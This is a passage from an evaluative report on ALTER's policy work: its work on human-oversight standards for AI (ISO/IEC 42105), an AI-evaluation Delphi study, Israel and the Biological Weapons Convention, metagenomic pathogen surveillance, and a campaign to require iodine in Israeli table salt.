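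The same activity can count as either control or oversight, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty goods. The inspection is oversight if the system is only the line, since the goods are finished when the inspector sees them, but it is control if the system includes the inspector, since it is then part of the process that determines what leaves the factory.

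Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to management and argue that it can affect how a company runs the system. The choice also makes it easy for a company that has promised control to keep that promise on paper. The template's other fields make this less useful, because the inspector misses the same faults under either label.

One reader suggested that the paper's standard is to prevent bad behaviour, while AI companies wait for the public to notice a problem and then try to fix it. Manheim replied that this was not quite his main point. He thinks that almost nobody supervises AI adequately in almost any application, and that companies that do so don't explain how. This claim goes well beyond the paper's evidence, because the paper reviews earlier literature and does not survey companies. He was more convincing about the most advanced models, where developers cannot yet list the failures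 a human supervisor should look for.

### From a paper to an international standard

ALTER hoped to get these ideas into ISO/IEC 42105, a standard on human oversight from the two main international standards organisations. National standards bodies began voting on the committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024), on December 20, 2024. A 12-week ballot on the next draft opened on November 24, 2025, according to ISO/IEC (2025). That draft and the final draft must each be approved by at least 75% of the bodies that vote, as ISO (2026) explains.

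In December 2025 ALTER was still seeking small wording changes and expected a final ballot only if the draft needed technical changes. By July 2026 the standard had reached the final stage, so the committee probably made technical changes. ALTER has not said whether these included its own suggestions. Publication was planned for late 2026, but the standard does not appear to be out yet. Manheim and colleagues had warned that an AI standard may be inadequate within a year, and nearly two years have passed since the committee draft.

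The paper's terminology has had limited success. ISO/IEC's summary of the standard uses "human oversight" for both controlling and monitoring an AI system, which makes control a part of oversight. This wording did not change between the 2024 and 2025 drafts, although Manheim and Homewood published their paper in between. ALTER says the standard includes their practical point, that having a person in the loop in name only is not enough. That matters more than the terminology, but the claim rests on ALTER's own account of the text.

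ALTER (2025) justified spending so much time on ISO by arguing that laws often expect organisations to follow best practice and that a standard can set the minimum. This is plausible, but the standard is non-binding guidance. A court could consider it alongside other evidence when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

ALTER also claimed that ISO standards would define terms such as "human oversight" for the European Union's AI Act, which is at best partly right. Under the Act, companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. Their own draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains requirements as well as guidance and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The German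 standards body DIN (2026) took public comments on it until October 7.

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO text as a European standard, as they did with a standard on how organisations manage AI, published in Slovenia as SIST's *Information technology* (2026). For human oversight they are writing a separate text, so the publication of ISO/IEC 42105 will not by itself settle the Act's meaning. It could still influence the people involved, since in Germany, for instance, the same working group handles both drafts.

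ALTER's other policy work is even harder to trace. It has asked that an ISO document on generative AI cover loss of control and bioterrorism. It also belongs to NIST's AI safety consortium, but members can share most of the consortium's work only with each other, so ALTER's contribution is nearly impossible to check. ALTER worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as well, though Manheim and Homewood later complained that the code did not define human oversight either.

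### Evals-Consensus

Evals-Consensus, launched in early 2026, is a loose alliance of people and organisations trying to establish which AI testing methods experts agree on. Irving Torres leads the coalition and Andrea Loehr leads its literature review, while Manheim has mainly helped with methods, contacts and fundraising. The project took up a large part of his time, but it is not ALTER's alone.

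The organisers first collected recommendations from existing research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which includes this review, lists more than fifty papers. Under its instructions, reviewers sort the recommendations without judging whether they are correct. That judgement was left to the next stage, a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round they see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. They stay anonymous to each other so that a famous colleague's opinion does not sway them.

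A Delphi study can show that experts agree, but not that they are right. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that researchers often report such agreement as if it proved that a practice worked. The results also depend on which experts take part. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that Evals-Consensus wanted people from government, universities and industry, and told readers they could nominate themselves. Volunteers may well be keener on formal testing than the engineers who would have to do it.

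The number of practices that experts agree on also depends on how the organisers define agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate Delphi study with 272 experts, counted a consensus only if at least 90% of ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Under this rule, 100 experts would reach consensus if 62 chose 4 and the rest chose 3 or 5, but would lose it if three of the 62 switched to 5, because only 59% would then be on the median, although opinion would hardly have changed.

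ALTER reported in July that the Delphi process was complete and the results paper was being written. If standards age as quickly as Manheim and colleagues believe, someone will have to repeat the process. Government institutes may be better placed to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects its international network to agree on further best practices for testing, especially for AI agents.

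## Biological weapons, disease surveillance and public health

ALTER wants Israel to join the Biological Weapons Convention, update its rules on dangerous research, look for unknown diseases in hospital patients and put iodine in table salt. Much of its work on biology and health is easier to assess than its influence on an international standard, because it can be judged by whether the Israeli government does what ALTER asks.

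### Israel and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering these agents and toxins. It allows work on vaccines and other defences, even with very dangerous pathogens.

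Because legality depends so much on purpose, an outsider would find it hard to tell a defensive laboratory from an offensive one, and the BWC has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

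Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but Israel has not signed it. According to *Israel Biological Overview*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, Israel prefers to handle disarmament regionally. Israel holds that the Middle East needs much more political stability, dialogue and trust before the treaty's aims can advance there.

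Much history supports Israel's position. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 and later built biological weapons in secret. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, unlike the BWC, in 2013 and then used chemical weapons again. A country that expects its neighbours to cheat gains little protection from their signatures. Israel also says very little about its own biological activities, so an enemy cannot rule out retaliation in kind. Giving up that ambiguity might encourage demands about the nuclear weapons that Israel is widely believed to have.

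The lack of inspections is also an argument for joining, because Israel would not have to open any laboratory to foreigners. It could continue its defensive research, which NTI says already appears regularly in open publications, and it would get a say in the treaty's decisions. Biological weapons would add little to the deterrence Israel gets from its air force and presumed nuclear arsenal, so if it has none, it would give up almost nothing by joining. If it does have them, it would have to destroy them, and staying out makes more sense from its point of view. US government assessments of Israel's activities conflict, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has such weapons.

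If Israel has no biological weapons, the case for joining the BWC seems stronger than the case against. But its neighbours might not follow. Egypt signed the BWC in 1972, had not ratified it 50 years later, and has long linked its position on such treaties to Israel's nuclear weapons.

By mid-2023, ALTER had worked with Israel's foreign ministry, Israeli academics and several delegations to the Biological Weapons Convention to find ways for Israel to take part in the treaty. Manheim and Rona Tobolsky had also attended the treaty's Ninth Review Conference in Geneva in late 2022, which set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including through verification measures. If members ever agree on inspections, the treaty would offer Israel more protection, but joining would also have greater drawbacks.

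The war almost stopped this work. In mid-2024 ALTER admitted that Israel's situation was "far less conducive to positive engagement", but argued that this made a significant change more plausible in the next few years. That December Manheim went to the members' annual meeting in Geneva, which failed because it had nobody to chair it. The search for a chair took up most of the day, and ALTER reported that Manheim used the time to discuss the obstacles to Israel joining.

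ALTER did not explain why a worse position should make change more likely. Perhaps an isolated government would want an easy way to show goodwill, and few are easier than joining a treaty that has no inspections. A crisis can also make officials reconsider a policy they have left alone for decades. However, Israel's condition for progress is a calmer region, and the war pushed that further away. Israel is still outside the treaty, and ALTER's later updates do not mention any government steps towards joining. The "coming few years" are not over, but so far nothing supports the prediction.

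### AI and the design of pathogens

On December 10, 2025, Manheim returned to the BWC for a side event organised by RAND, where he presented his RAND report on how people might use AI to design pathogens in the future. ALTER says the aim was to make the risk concrete enough for policymakers to act on.

The report used two Delphi panels. Asking experts is a sensible way to start, given what the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes as "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of AI-enabled biological tools. Some of that data will be hard to get because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), laws and treaty obligations make it difficult for researchers to study whether AI-designed toxins would work.

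The same report describes the first use of generative AI to design a whole viral genome, for a virus that infects bacteria, not people. It also notes that developers are adding chat interfaces to specialised biological software, so people with less training can use it. It is unclear how much this adds to the overall risk, and the effect may well differ between novices and experts.

Experts can also be badly wrong about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a different panel, which estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Answering questions about experiments is much easier than carrying them out, so the danger did not necessarily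 arrive five years early. Still, policymakers should not take much comfort when a panel, including one of Manheim's, judges that an ability is a long way off.

AI may also expose weaknesses in the treaty itself. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes a 2025 Paris workshop of about 25 experts, argues that the BWC predates current AI and is poorly suited to it. This is only partly right. The treaty covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a country that used AI to design a biological weapon would still violate it. The problem is detecting the violation. The BWC also binds governments, so national law has to restrain companies and lone researchers.

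### Israel's rules on dangerous research

Israel has had a law on research with pathogens since 2008, but has implemented only part of it. In *Aspects of Preventing the Leakage of Biological Pathogens* (2025), the State Comptroller, Israel's official auditor, describes an audit it carried out between August and November 2024. In 16 years, health ministers had twice updated the list of pathogens the law covers, but had never issued regulations on how to implement the law or supervise laboratories. Of the 43 institutions permitted to hold pathogens, 22 had no internal committee to approve work with them.

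The auditors also sent questions to all 43 institutions. Of the 24 that replied, six said they held no pathogens, so the detailed answers came from 18. These included all four institutions with laboratories at the second-highest safety level, the more important group. Because 19 institutions did not reply, the auditors' findings on everyday security may miss some of the worst cases.

Two of the gaps are close to ALTER's concerns. One is synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. A government council on disease-agent research had concluded that the field needed attention, but the Health Ministry did nothing. Other countries already control purchases of potentially hazardous DNA sequences. The other gap is the publication of research that could help someone make a weapon. The research council had not discussed how to regulate this since 2008, and the police and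 the National Security Council disagreed about who was responsible for the security side. The State Comptroller of Israel recommended that the research council look at the question now, including how AI tools could help people find and use published research.

These findings support ALTER's view that Israel needs new rules. ALTER can't take credit for them, because the audit ended in November 2024 and ALTER was only beginning to talk to Israel's biosafety community in mid-2025. Since then Manheim has spoken at the council's annual seminar about when to worry about malicious uses of AI and what to do about them. ALTER reported that this led to useful conversations about changing Israeli laws and regulations, but in mid-2026 much of that was on hold because of the war. If the ministry does act, it will probably be more because of the comptroller's criticism than the seminar.

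ALTER may have more opportunities outside Israel. It has taken part in early international discussions about biological safety standards for cloud labs, which run experiments that customers control remotely. A project on these standards is only an idea so far, but it would draw on what ALTER has learned about standards committees.

### Looking for unknown pathogens

By 2025 ALTER had moved its biosecurity work towards practical measures such as protective equipment, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and metagenomic surveillance. ALTER made this change because other organisations were turning a decade of ideas about extreme biological risks into engineering projects. Of these measures, ALTER has worked most on metagenomic surveillance.

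Most laboratory tests look for a particular pathogen that a doctor already suspects. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, including the patient's own, and software works out which organisms it came from. It can therefore detect a microbe that nobody suspected. *The evolution of diagnostic microbiology* credits the technique with helping researchers discover several viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19.

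Manheim had already co-written a paper on the policy questions, *Managing the Transition to Widespread Metagenomic Monitoring* (Liang, Wagstaff et al., 2022). ALTER then looked at how Israeli laboratories were using sequencing and worked on a plan for a national network with Isabel Meusel, who led the resulting paper. The plan builds on a design in *Threat Net* (Sharma, Pannu et al., 2023), which proposed sequencing samples from patients with symptoms in hospital emergency departments. Detecting an outbreak early there could give a country time to contain it and start on a vaccine or treatment.

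ALTER hoped to submit the paper around the start of 2024. The journal *Health Security* accepted it in 2025, and ALTER announced its publication in mid-2026. ALTER argues that Israel would be a good place to try such a network because it is small and has advanced healthcare and experts in computational genomics.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how detection works. Suppose that hospitals treating 30% of the country's emergency patients take part, and that sequencing finds a new pathogen in 80% of the infected patients they test. Each infected person who goes to an emergency department then has a 24% chance of revealing the outbreak (0.3 × 0.8). The chance that at least one of the first ten does so is:

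1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

That looks very good, but many more people would already have the disease. If one infected person in 20 goes to an emergency department, ten patients mean about 200 infections, and the number keeps growing while the laboratory runs its tests.

The calculation also assumes that the ten patients are spread across the country's hospitals. Early cases often come from one family, workplace or town, and may all go to the same hospital. In that case the chance of detection falls from 94% to about 30%, because it depends almost entirely on whether that hospital belongs to the network. A small country could avoid this problem by including all its large hospitals, which is a good argument for starting in Israel. For the same reason, a successful Israeli pilot would be only a rough guide to how a partial network would perform in a much larger country.

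Few pandemics are likely to start in Israel. It has about one in 800 of the world's people, so if new diseases were equally likely to start with anyone, roughly one pandemic in 800 would begin there. The network would mostly catch diseases that travellers brought in, and it would be more valuable for teaching other countries how to build one.

The cost is very uncertain. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* gives a range of about $130 to more than $600 a sample for consumables alone, while one American hospital test costs around $3,000. A network that sequenced 100 samples a day would spend $4.7 million a year at $130 each, or $109.5 million at $3,000. The higher total is probably much too high, because a national network could save money by running many samples together. The $4.7 million leaves out staff and analysis, so it is too low.

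RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* says decision-makers lack evidence on the cost and performance of different detection system designs. It compares three, which start with patients' symptoms, signals from wearable devices or environmental samples. A pilot in Israel would provide real figures for the symptom-based design.

Someone also has to act on the results. If one sample in 1,000 produced a false alarm, a network of this size would have about 36 a year, and officials would have to decide each time whether to investigate, isolate patients or warn other countries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) argues that governments should prepare staff and response plans while they build the detection system. This is a serious difficulty for Israel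 because the war has left its officials little time for infectious disease policy.

Britain is further ahead than Israel. Its health security agency leads mSCAPE, a programme that analyses genetic material from samples to detect and track emerging pathogens, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. An emergency-department network in Israel could still provide information that the British programme does not. ALTER has published a plan and joined the International Pathogen Surveillance Network, which the World Health Organization (WHO) hosts, but it has not reported that the Israeli government has decided to build or pay for anything.

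### Iodine in table salt

The salt campaign is the best test of ALTER's influence in Israel, because ALTER is asking for one specific regulation. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which are essential for a baby's brain development before and after birth. Many countries add iodine to salt because it is cheap and people hardly notice it, but Israel has not required this.

Israel's first national iodine survey, published in 2017, found a median urinary iodine level of 83 micrograms per litre in schoolchildren and 61 in pregnant women. The WHO regards at least 100 as adequate for schoolchildren and at least 150 for pregnant women.

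ALTER estimated in 2023 that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born in Israel by four points, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. ALTER did not show how it arrived at this number. Severe deficiency harms the brain, but the effect of milder deficiency is much less clear. A British study found lower verbal IQ in children whose mothers had been short of iodine early in pregnancy, though those mothers may also have differed in other ways. A trial in India and Thailand compared iodine with a placebo in mildly deficient pregnant women and found no difference in their children's development at age five or six.

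Pregnant women in the Israeli survey were considerably more iodine-deficient than those in the trial, so the trial does not refute ALTER's estimate of four IQ points. That estimate is possible but far from established. Iodising salt would be worthwhile even if the estimate is too high, because it costs only a few cents per person each year. About 180,000 children are born in Israel annually, and a gain of even half a point each would be worth far more than the cost of iodising salt.

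At first the campaign made little progress. In 2023 the salt manufacturer indicated support, but the Health Ministry was not treating the matter as a priority, and then the war began. ALTER used some of its contract income to pay a lobbyist, and on December 23, 2024 supporters introduced a bill with several co-sponsors in the Knesset. By mid-2025 ALTER reported that the health and industry ministries had both signalled clear support, and Manheim was due to speak at a Knesset meeting on July 16.

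By the end of 2025 the Health Ministry had committed to a regulation requiring iodine in table salt and had sent it for regulatory review. Officials were still working out how to announce it, monitor it and deal with any effect on prices, and hoped to finish soon. In mid-2026 the regulation was still under review and the ministry had not published it for public comment. ALTER called the outcome a "nominal success" and the delay frustrating. If its estimate of the harm is roughly right, the delay has also done serious harm, because roughly 270,000 children were born in the 18 months after the bill.

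In mid-2025, ALTER wrote that ministries supported "universal iodization", which usually includes the salt that food companies use, but the later commitment was for table salt. If the final regulation leaves out bread and other processed foods, it could miss much of the salt that people eat.

It is hard to say how much of the progress is due to ALTER. ALTER did not discover the problem, which the national survey had already shown. But the ministry had the survey results for years without requiring iodine, and it changed its position within about a year of the bill. The account of what happened in between is mostly ALTER's, and doctors or officials may have been pressing for the same thing. Even so, the sequence of a lobbyist, a bill and then a ministry commitment is much more convincing evidence of influence than anything in ALTER's work on the BWC.
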